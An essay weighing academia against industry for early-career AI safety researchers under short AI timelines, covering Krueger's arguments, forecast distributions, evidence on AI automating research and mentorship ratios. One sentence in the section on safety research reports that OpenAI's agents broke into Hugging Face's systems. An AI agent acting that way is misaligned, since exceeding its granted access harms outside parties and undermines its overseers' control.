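# Academia or industry for early-career AI safety researchers when AI timelines may be short

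## What are the two routes, and how did the disagreement begin?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including by acting against their developers' intentions. Some of it is experimental, with researchers looking for ways existing models misbehave and trying out fixes. Some of it is mathematical and concerns systems that nobody has built yet. People who want to do this research for a living have two main places to learn it. They can go to a university, usually for a doctorate, or straight to an AI company, meaning a firm that develops the most capable ("frontier") models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. People in the field often call these firms "labs".

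In most sciences, choosing between academia and industry is a question of pay, freedom and taste. The choice is harder in AI safety because many of the people facing it think that AI may transform the world, or take over research itself, within a few years. A doctorate takes about four to six years, so someone who expects short timelines has to ask whether the training will end in time to be useful.

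### The vocabulary of the argument

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. Other writers use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) or "superhuman AI", so forecasts with different dates may be about different things.

A person's timelines are their probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. Somebody might put 30% on arrival before 2030, 30% on the 2030s, and the rest on later dates or never. People with "short timelines" put a lot of the probability on the next few years. An arrival scenario is a date or range of dates assumed to be true for the sake of argument. The person in the example has several to plan for.

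Two more terms come from the way charitable donors compare causes. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives, and tractability is how much extra effort raises the chance of solving it. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people who want to do good with their careers, estimated in an older career review that only around 300 people were doing technical work on existential risks from AI, and called the field highly neglected for that reason. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of something comparably permanent.) It rated the problem moderately tractable, but was very unsure of that rating. Leverage is the difference one person's work can make if a given arrival scenario is the true one. It depends on both neglectedness and tractability, because an extra researcher tends to add more to a smaller field, but only if more effort can help solve the problem.

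People in this debate also distinguish direct work, which reduces risk through its own results, from field-building, which increases the number or skill of other people working on the problem. A professor supervising a good doctoral project does both, which is one reason the two sides have trouble agreeing on how valuable a year of a professor's work is.

### The stages of each career

A doctoral student spends years on research under a supervisor and, if things go well, learns to choose research questions as well as answer them. 80,000 Hours thinks the main benefit is probably this practice in setting and carrying out one's own agenda. It also considers a doctorate close to the default for anyone who wants to become a research lead, someone who chooses the questions and directs other researchers. The next step is usually a postdoctoral post, a fixed-term research job of a year or more in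 somebody else's group. A few people then get a tenure-track post, a faculty job on probation that becomes permanent ("tenure") if the university approves of their work after some years. Tenure-track faculty run a group, raise money for it, teach, and supervise doctoral students.

At a company, a newcomer may start with a residency or fellowship, which is a paid placement lasting some months. OpenAI offered a six-month one when 80,000 Hours wrote its review. The permanent jobs divide roughly into research engineer and research scientist. According to *AI safety researcher career review*, an older guide, researchers direct the research programme while engineers create the systems and do the analysis. Many people join as scientists straight from a doctorate. But 80,000 Hours found that the distinction between contributors and research leads was becoming less clear at some large companies, so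 someone without a doctorate can start as a contributor and become a lead.

Plenty of safety researchers work in neither place. Nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research employ them, and so do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Fellowship programmes, which are mentored research placements of a few months, take in beginners; MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the best-known independent one, and Anthropic runs its own. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from around the end of 2025, treats the nonprofits as a "third path" for people who want to avoid both corporate constraints and the slowness of universities. Most of them live on money from a small circle of donors. (Transformer itself, a publication about AI, gets most of its funding from the largest of these, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.)

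All of these overlap. Richardson, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, spends 35% of the working week at a nonprofit called LawZero and mentors for MATS in both roles.

### Krueger's choice in 2021

Much of the written argument goes back to a job offer to David Krueger. He came to AI in 2012 through an online course on neural networks. He had thought human-level AI was a century away, but the course led him to conclude that it might be only a couple of decades off. In *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), he recalls arriving in 2013 at the University of Montreal, then about the best place in the world for the subject, and finding that the experts had mostly not thought about whether AI might cause human extinction. He told his labmates over drinks that superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth", and they looked at him as if he were crazy. One of his supervisors, Yoshua Bengio, blamed such worries on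 people reading too much science fiction. Krueger's reply to the group's mailing list started a 66-message thread.

Krueger, who by then had a tenure-track post at Cambridge, explained in *AI x-risk reduction* (2021) why he preferred it to a job at a company ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He saw two good arguments for industry. Companies offer more resources and fewer duties outside research, and since a company will probably build AGI, people inside it can influence how it does so. But he argued that an academic can mentor more people and that a professor has a better platform for public advocacy. Academia also suited his temperament, since he did not much like coding, had more ideas than he could pursue alone, enjoyed managing, writing and giving talks, and did not want a boss.

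That last group of reasons does not carry over to other people. Krueger said as much when he listed what he thought the choice depended on: timelines, personal fit, and whether a person expects to matter mainly through their own research or through influence on others. He guessed that for most people influence could easily be the larger part. He made an exception for anyone with a clear research agenda, an account of how it would reduce the risk, and a well-examined belief that it would advance much less without them. Such a person has a strong case for concentrating on direct work.

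He wrote that academia starts to look like a clear win "within 5-10 years", which seems to mean that a faculty post is the better choice if advanced AI is at least that far off. He added that one would need to be quite confident in very short timelines to think industry is better.

The comments under the post raised most of the points in the later dispute. The writer of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, expected to enlarge the field more by publishing work that opens up new problems than by mentoring, since ordinary doctoral programmes supply mentors anyway. This commenter also thought that early research matters more than late research, which favours the setting where a person becomes productive sooner, and believed that setting was industry. Another reader worried about language research, where many people already credited companies with nearly all the important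 results of the previous three years, and where a safety-minded professor might have no impact except through graduates who left for companies. Krueger suggested partnering with industry or lobbying for large government grants, and said that he had more faith than most in small-scale experiments. When a reader asked about the company that eventually builds transformative AI, he conceded that an insider there would have more influence than an outsider in academia, but said it is hard to know in advance which company that is.

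### Three decisions that look like one

In the most useful comment for a beginner, a commenter asked whether the 5–10 years for "academia" applied to somebody starting a tenure-track job now, and if so, whether the figure for somebody starting a doctorate would be more like 10–15. Krueger answered yes.

"Academia or industry" covers at least three decisions, and people talk past each other when they conflate them. The decisions are whether to start a doctorate, where to go after finishing it, and whether to take a faculty post, which only arises for people who have an offer. Krueger was deciding whether to take a faculty post. He could begin supervising students almost at once, whereas a new doctoral student mostly has learning ahead. An undergraduate who cites Krueger's 5–10 years is using a figure from someone much further along in their career.

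Even the 10–15 year figure is somewhat doubtful, because it was another person's guess, which Krueger accepted in one word. A doctorate takes four to six years and a postdoctoral post one to three, which adds up to between five and nine years before a faculty job, so a strict calculation would stretch the upper end to nearly 20. But doctoral students also produce research before they reach a faculty job. The figure is best taken as a reminder that the threshold is longer for people earlier in their careers.

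Someone who already holds a doctorate has put in those years, so timelines affect only what their next job can achieve. One commenter noted that even then the two paths stay close for a while, since a person can try for a tenure-track post at a leading university and, if that fails, become a research scientist at a company, losing perhaps two years to postdoctoral work. Starting a doctorate therefore postpones the choice between a university and a company.

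### The update of September 2022

A year into the Cambridge job, Krueger published a follow-up. He had talked to a lot of people considering doctorates, and many started out thinking industry was obviously better. He listed three reasons he kept hearing, called them all valid, and answered each.

- To the argument from short timelines he replied that universities were still the best means of training and credentialing people quickly, and that a plan should consider how neglected and tractable each arrival scenario is as well as how likely.
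- To the argument that safety researchers need access to large models he replied that open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) existed and would go on existing, that companies seemed keen to give academics access, and that a junior employee might not be much better placed than an academic.
- To the argument that academic incentives pull people towards less relevant topics he replied that the pull was real but weakening, that the right supervisor leaves a student almost total freedom, and that companies have a bad incentive of their own, which is to build things whether or not building them is wise.

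The rest of the update describes the job. He was enjoying it tremendously, far more than he had enjoyed being a student. Teaching took less time than he had feared, though marking took more. Perhaps his main complaint was that Cambridge would not let him supervise more than eight doctoral students at once. He had also worked with large models less than he wanted. He expected to spend about $1 million a year as a professor, but philanthropic money was so plentiful that it had begun to seem worth thinking about how to spend $10 million a year or more.

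He had found it hard to do graduate work among people who neither understood the risk nor cared about it, and he thought anyone choosing a programme or an employer should give a lot of weight to having colleagues who understood it and cared about it. He also suggested that students coordinate to end up in the same places.

### What Krueger did next, and what changed around him

In March 2023 Krueger published a short note, "Publish or Perish", urging safety researchers to make their work legible to academics. The same year he initiated the public statement, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies and many professors, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He then joined the founding team of the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and left in early 2024 after about six months. He told Henri Mattila in 2026, in *Preventing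 Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that he left because the job prevented him from continuing his public outreach and because he thought the institute's technical research and safety testing were too immature given the danger and liable to give false assurance.

He also moved from Cambridge to Montreal. His official CIFAR biography, *David Krueger*, lists him as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal with a research chair awarded in 2025, and MATS's *David Krueger* lists him as a mentor in that programme. He now seems to work mainly on Evitable, a nonprofit he announced in November 2025 to organise the public against what he calls the reckless race to superintelligence. The first three jobs he advertised, in *My new nonprofit Evitable is hiring* (2025), were non-research roles in operations, communications and running his office. In 2026 forum comments, collected as *David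 Scott Krueger*, he described himself as working full-time on Evitable. By September, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace, he told Anadolu Agency (2026) that slowing down would not be enough and asked for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on building more powerful systems.

Krueger's doubts about research predate the nonprofit. In *David Krueger*, a Future of Life Institute profile from his Cambridge years, he wrote that technical research was unlikely to play a decisive role. A large part of his case for the faculty post had always been the platform and the students.

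He seems not to have compared the two routes at length again. His closest remark, made to Transformer, was that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the best models. According to the article, access also varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

In 2022 he guessed that within about five years safety might be mainstream enough to be a good career move for an academic. Evidence reported in Transformer suggests this happened early. Naomi Saphra, who researches interpretability (what goes on inside a model) at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. His hopes for academic work on large models have held up less well. Less than a decade ago a university group could train a language model on a handful of GPUs, the chips used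 for this work, whereas a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars. His 2021 advice to consider Google, because nobody seemed to be going there, is out of date now that Google and DeepMind have merged their AI research.

Both AI companies and the alternatives to them have received large sums of money. LawZero, which Bengio founded in 2025, won CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments in September 2026, The Straits Times reported in *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*. Anthropic's stock-market listing made many of its employees millionaires, according to CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). In that CBS interview, Bengio said that researchers at AI companies should reconsider what they are doing if they care about humanity and democracy.

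Krueger's own timelines have also shortened. He told Mattila that superhuman AI will probably arrive within four years, which is less than the 5–10 years he thought would make a faculty post a clear win, and far less than the 10–15 for a new doctoral student. Taken alone, his 2021 rule now favours industry for anyone who shares his forecast. He could reply that two of his three considerations don't depend on dates, and that he always thought a person has more leverage if AI comes later. But he has spent much of the time since 2021 trying to delay superhuman AI, rather than showing that a professor's research can be useful within four years. Working to delay AI is a third answer to the question, though few people leaving university could do the same.

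## How long might a new researcher have before AI changes research?

British doctorates usually take three or four years and American ones five to seven, partly because many American students start without a master's degree. Someone who applies at the end of 2026 would start in autumn 2027 and finish between 2030 and 2034. Krueger currently guesses that superhuman AI will probably arrive within four years, which would be by about the time the earliest of these students finish.

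Other forecasters give dates decades apart, and most are themselves unsure by decades. A forecaster's single best guess of the year is therefore not much help to a prospective student, who needs to know how likely AI is to arrive before they finish.

### How to read a forecast

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord discusses two useful examples in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought. One is the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among people with short timelines. His forecast is for AI that can match or beat the best human specialists at almost any kind of mental work.

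Kokotajlo's most likely single year for such AI is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then, because much of his probability is spread over a long tail of later dates. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a 10% chance on either side. So even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, thought there was a fair chance that people starting a doctorate now would be in mid-career before it happened.

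Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a similar shape but is broader. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a 1-in-5 chance that it arrives in the next five years. His definition is more demanding, however, because it requires AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. An AI could match the best experts at desk work some years before it doubled the pace of science, so part of the eight-year gap between the two medians comes from the definitions.

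### The chance of finishing in time

A student who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2027 would finish in autumn 2032, a few months before the next American presidential term ends in January 2033. Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution by presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. The last two figures add up to a 37% chance that the AI has not arrived by January 2033. Moving the date back to autumn 2032 adds about a point, so on this forecast the student has slightly less than a 40% chance of finishing before the AI arrives.

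Ord doesn't break down his own forecast this way, so the probability for autumn 2032 has to be interpolated. He puts about 20% on the five years to early 2031 and 50% on the whole period to 2038. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, about 27% of it falls before autumn 2032, and the student has about a 73% chance of finishing first. The same method gives rough figures for shorter and longer programmes, rounded to the nearest 5%.

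| Length of doctorate | Finish | Chance of finishing first, Kokotajlo's forecast of early 2026 | Chance of finishing first, Ord's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | autumn 2030 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 years | autumn 2032 | 40% | 75% |
| 7 years | autumn 2034 | 30% | 65% |

A short programme helps more on Kokotajlo's forecast, where going from seven years to three adds about 20 points.

These percentages include scenarios in which transformative AI arrives before the student enrols. If it has not arrived by the first day, the student's odds are somewhat better. For the five-year programme, they would be in the mid-forties on Kokotajlo's numbers and about 76% on Ord's.

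The figures are also too optimistic in another way, because a doctorate that ends a month before AI transforms the world isn't worth much as training. If the student wants five years of work afterwards, the deadline moves to autumn 2037, and the chance of having that long falls to a bit under a quarter for Kokotajlo and just over half for Ord.

However, a student has not necessarily wasted their time if AI changes research before they finish. Ord makes a similar calculation for writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have an effect. He concludes that a 1-in-5 chance of being too late removes about a fifth of the book's expected value. Most of a book's value comes after publication, but doctoral students publish papers as they go, so a student who gets three years into a five-year programme has probably done some useful research, even if the programme never leads to the career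 they planned.

### Slower panels and a much faster update

Large panels tend to give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the institute defines AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of specialists at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. That date is 18 years after our student finishes, so the danger of running out of time looks small, although a median doesn't show how much probability the panel puts on the next few years.

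Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, whose 2026 edition ends with the prediction "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. That makes the forecast of little use to a prospective student.

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked thousands of people who publish at the top AI conferences when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In its late-2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, 13 years sooner than in the survey a year before. As Ord points out, individual answers varied widely, and the combined forecast's 80% interval ran from years to centuries. The survey is also three years old, which is a long time in this field.

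Recent forecasting errors give some reason to move the panels' dates earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. But underestimating 18 months of progress on benchmarks and products doesn't prove that a panel is wrong about 2050.

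The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is at the other extreme and has changed its forecasts several times this year. One milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts by a large amount in a single update (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

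They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. At roughly that stage, a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord used, the chance of reaching nearly the same threshold before 2028 was somewhere between 10% and 27%, so the table's figures for Kokotajlo are out of date.

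A rough correction is to assume that the November range is right for the period before 2028 and that Kokotajlo's old distribution keeps its shape after that. Our student's chance of finishing a five-year doctorate first is then about 16% to 30%. Even this is probably too high, because whatever moved the early part of the forecast should have moved the later part too.

Lifland and colleagues wrote their update quickly, say it may contain errors, and call their analysis of what went wrong with their earlier model highly preliminary. In August, the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed of AI progress that they now think AI is already causing. They changed their forecast this much in three months, so they could change it again, in either direction. But a student still has reason to take the update seriously, because its main source of evidence was an outside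 investigation of a leading AI company, and people who disagree with it often don't disagree by much. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

### Which date matters for a career?

Ord chose his definition to set a deadline by which people would want their work to have had its effect. A research career could have an earlier deadline. If AI does most AI research by 2028, and the rest of the economy changes only in the 2030s, someone who graduates in 2032 will have finished before transformative AI but too late for the job they trained for.

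Once AI can automate AI research, AI that beats human experts at everything else could soon follow. It does in the AI Futures Project's scenarios, because automated research speeds up AI progress. The gap could also be long if progress depends on more than research labour, or if AI that is superb at machine learning experiments turns out to be mediocre at other work.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise in six months takes six to eighteen months. If that also holds over longer periods, which is far from certain, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2031. A five-year doctorate started in 2027 would still be under way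 on either date.

### How much research does AI do now?

OpenAI's claim about the intern depends heavily on the definition. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, and OpenAI added that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

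OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration*, published in November, estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task with tools, such as a computer's command line.) For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. So a month after the company declared that its intern existed, unaided agents still failed to complete about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person a working day. Success rates also varied a lot by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

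These are internal estimates from a company with an interest in the answer, and they don't come from a fixed test. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. If researchers learned to delegate tasks the agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved, whereas the figures would understate progress if researchers started handing over harder tasks.

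In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the rise is due to lenient rating. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's graph of automation levels and projected a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027, but extrapolating from the steepest part of such a curve is risky.

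METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, conducted the investigation behind the November forecasts. It spent 11 weeks on internal data from Anthropic and about 15 interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is unusually hard to evaluate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the conclusions at length. On an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the current speed-up. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next year.

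For someone choosing a career, how AI contributed matters at least as much as the total speedup. METR heard that the acceleration came mainly from AI helping people, with only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system, and it is hard to reconcile with overall progress that only doubled, unless most of the extra output was in work that does not limit progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to his summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid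 Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI working alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models.

Ramez Naam makes the most thorough sceptical case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that the longest real tasks an AI can complete 80% of the time are about 9 minutes long based on Google's internal data and 16 minutes based on OpenAI's, after an adjustment in the AI's favour for ambiguous or impossible requests. Forecasts that start from benchmark scores imply tasks 33 to 41 times as long. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the recent acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but several other inputs could still explain it.

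Naam's 16 minutes and OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours can both be right, since the first describes what an AI does reliably and the second what it does about half the time. Which figure matters depends on how hard the output is to check. An agent that fails half the time is still very useful if a researcher can see at a glance whether its output works, but it saves almost no time if checking a result takes as long as producing it. A good deal of safety research is about claims such as that a model has no hidden goals, which are much harder to check than whether a program runs faster.

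All of this evidence comes from inside companies. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) independently tested whether agents could produce whole papers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions of two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A further run on one of the questions, using a different company's model, had much the same result. Two papers are a tiny sample, authors may be hard to please on questions they have spent months on, and newer models have come out since. Still, the agents' success at engineering and failure to produce an acceptable paper fit the pattern in the companies' own figures.

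### What happens to the value of research skills?

Research takes several skills, including execution and judgement. Execution means writing code, running experiments, fixing what breaks and making plots. Judgement means choosing a question worth asking, noticing that a result is too good to be true, and knowing when to give up. Newcomers usually get hired for execution and develop judgement as they work.

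The pessimistic view for newcomers is that skill at carrying out research is quickly losing its value, and survey answers from OpenAI's staff fit that view. The company asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae describes another internal survey, in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer with a model from 2024. These were hypothetical questions put to a small number of enthusiasts. But if nearly all of them would choose the model over a mid-career engineer, a newcomer whose main asset is being able to get an experiment running has reason to worry.

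The hopeful view is that judgement becomes more valuable when carrying out research takes less effort. By October, OpenAI's researchers were each running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, and two thirds of them ran at least four at once during busy periods. With so many experiments under way, the shortage is of people who can decide which ones to run and whether to believe the results. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgement and experiment planning among the agents' weaknesses, and notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. When OpenAI asked where the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, its September model, had come from, the researchers who worked on its initial training credited all of them to people.

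That advantage may not last long. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and this time researchers who worked on the initial training described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. One interviewee had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer. In the median run of Lifland and colleagues' model, once they fit it to METR's findings, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. A simple extrapolation of research taste gives a Superhuman AI Researcher between July and September 2027. However, nobody has measured research taste directly, and Lifland and colleagues used their model to infer the median-researcher estimate from the speed of progress. The papers that Kirgis and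 colleagues' agents produced are some evidence against that estimate, though those agents ran on an older AI model.

AI may take longer to change safety research than most other kinds of research. The OpenAI staff who work on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named, for both models. OpenAI also increased human effort on safety and alignment by 77% between January and September, a larger absolute increase than in any other major research area. Some of the increase followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So at least one AI company was putting more people onto safety while automating other kinds of research. That doesn't necessarily mean more jobs for beginners, since some of the increase came from existing researchers who switched to safety.

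Delegating research to agents complicates training because people mostly develop judgement by doing the work themselves. A researcher learns to distrust clean results after spending a week on one that came from a bug. Students who hand every experiment to an agent will finish sooner but may never learn this, although doing everything by hand would leave them with a fraction of their peers' output. The best balance is a matter of guesswork, because nobody has yet followed a group of students through a whole doctorate with agents this capable.

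Doctoral students should probably start choosing their own research questions earlier. Many spend their first years carrying out a supervisor's ideas and get to their own questions towards the end. If judgement will stay valuable for only a few more years, a student who starts in 2027 should be choosing questions, and finding out which of them were bad, in the first year.

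## Which setting trains researchers better and faster?

People mostly learn research judgement from someone more experienced, who can tell them which of their ideas are bad before they spend months on them. Good mentors are scarce, so it matters how many newcomers each one can take on. In *AI x-risk reduction*, Krueger guessed that an academic can produce about 10 new researchers in five years, compared with about 3 for someone in industry. He called this a quick estimate and didn't explain how he reached it.

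The figure of 10 is plausible. Cambridge later limited Krueger to eight doctoral students at once, and eight students on four-year doctorates would average two graduates a year, or 10 in five years. The figure of 3 is harder to check because a newcomer at a company may learn from a whole team and does not formally graduate.

### Ten researchers against three

Krueger's argument was about growth, since people who learn research can go on to teach it. Suppose every trainee starts training others after five years, at the same rate as their own mentor. The professor and the first 10 graduates then train another 110 people in the second five years, for a total of 120. The industry mentor and the first 3 trainees train another 12, for a total of 15. The professor's lead grows from about three to one after five years to eight to one after ten.

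However, this assumes that every graduate becomes a professor. One commenter under Krueger's post called getting a tenure-track job at a top-20 university "Really hard", and most graduates would probably end up elsewhere. If one graduate in ten becomes a professor and the others train people at the industry rate, the ten-year total falls from 120 to 57.

Delay matters even more if timelines are short. A new professor starts with no students. If two join each year and take four years each, the first two finish at the end of year four, and only four have finished after five years. Suppose also that the company mentor takes on one newcomer every 20 months, which gives Krueger's figure of three in five years, and that each can work fairly independently after a year.

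| Time since the mentor started | Graduates from a new professor's group | Newcomers a company mentor has trained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0 | 2 |
| 4 years | 2 | 2 |
| 5 years | 4 | 3 |
| 10 years | 14 | 6 |

Krueger now expects superhuman AI within about four years, and the two mentors are tied at four years. The one-year training period is only an illustration, and it favors companies because many of their recruits arrive with a doctorate or years of experience gained elsewhere. The table also leaves out the research that students do before they graduate, and a professor who already has a full group doesn't face the initial delay.

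Training a second generation takes even longer, because graduates usually have to do postdoctoral work before supervising students. If a doctorate takes four years and a postdoc two, the first of the second generation will graduate ten years after their supervisor began a doctorate. A company trainee could be helping newcomers within two or three years. Compounding growth from trainees training others therefore probably favours universities only if there is plenty of time for it.

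Krueger's ratio measures what a mentor achieves, so it doesn't show where beginners would learn most. Someone choosing where to train might well prefer to be one of the 3 rather than one of the 10.

### Would the students have found a mentor anyway?

Rohin Shah was the commenter who told Krueger that ordinary doctoral programmes already supply mentors. He wrote the *Alignment Newsletter* and worked on safety at DeepMind after a doctorate at Berkeley. If Shah is right, a safety-minded professor adds fewer researchers to the field than they train. For example, if eight of Krueger's ten graduates would have become safety researchers under somebody else, Krueger has added two. Shah also had a reason specific to his own work, much of which was meant to clarify concepts that the whole field uses, but he accepted that this might not apply to Krueger.

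A different point in favour of universities is that starting a doctorate can add somebody to the field, even if the supervisor does nothing special. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, a forum post by someone who quit a German doctorate in AI safety, points out that a student may take a doctoral place from a person with no interest in safety. A safety organisation would have filled its vacancy with another safety researcher anyway. The argument is weaker for departments where safety is already fashionable, because the next applicant may want to work on it too.

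Shah's reply also depends on how much a generic doctorate teaches a safety researcher. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan think doctorates are excellent at teaching students to predict whether a project will work, but do very little to teach them to judge whether the result would matter for safety. If they are right, students in an ordinary programme have to learn the second skill elsewhere, perhaps at safety workshops or through an internship, and a supervisor who knows the field is worth more than Shah allowed.

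### What a doctorate teaches

The post mainly gives the views of Adam Gleave, who did a doctorate at Berkeley and founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. He thinks a doctorate is usually the best preparation for becoming a research lead but not for most other roles, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests. Someone who wants to be a very strong research engineer will learn faster on a great engineering team, and a doctorate is of limited use to people going into communications, project management or operations.

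Gleave's argument depends on how often a newcomer gets feedback. Testing an idea alone could easily take six months, so a newcomer could test about ten in five years. An experienced mentor should have a sense of how promising an idea is on hearing it, so a student who proposes one a week gets more than 200 judgements in the same time. A mentor's opinion is less reliable than an experiment, because mentors are sometimes wrong, but the student also hears the reasoning. Gleave advises students to learn to predict the judgements of as many good researchers as possible, including postdocs and promising senior students. Students will eventually disagree with their supervisor, which he takes as a sign that they are on their way to becoming research leads.

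A doctorate also comes with three to five years of funding, which Gleave estimates is enough to try two or more ambitious research agendas. At companies, managers often set the research direction, so junior staff get little practice at choosing questions. Gleave thinks safety nonprofits often have the same problem, and that many of their researchers are too junior to be good mentors. He admits that a lot of doctoral students waste their freedom on low-risk, incremental work.

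Gleave also notes that even at companies, most research leads seem to have doctorates, but this is weaker evidence for doctoral training than it looks. The companies that first saw the promise of deep learning competed fiercely for doctoral students from the few university groups that took it seriously, as Cho recalls in *i sensed anxiety and frustration at NeurIPS’24*. Some of those recruits will be senior by now, so many of today's research leads would have doctorates even if the degree had taught them nothing about leading research.

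Coding agents may weaken the argument about feedback. If an experiment that took six months now takes two weeks, a newcomer learns much more from results and depends less on a mentor's judgment. Gleave already thought that working without a mentor might be only a modest disadvantage in parts of interpretability, where results come quickly. Agents could speed up results in other subjects too, which would help company engineers and independent researchers as well as students. Mentors should keep more of their value where results are hard to check.

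Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead typically takes around five years. He concedes that this path looks unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within five years, but much better to someone who expects it in ten, since that leaves about five years of work as a lead. He also allows that the field may not need many more research agendas. If today's approaches to safety are roughly sufficient, people may do more good by applying them at a larger scale, and companies train people well for that.

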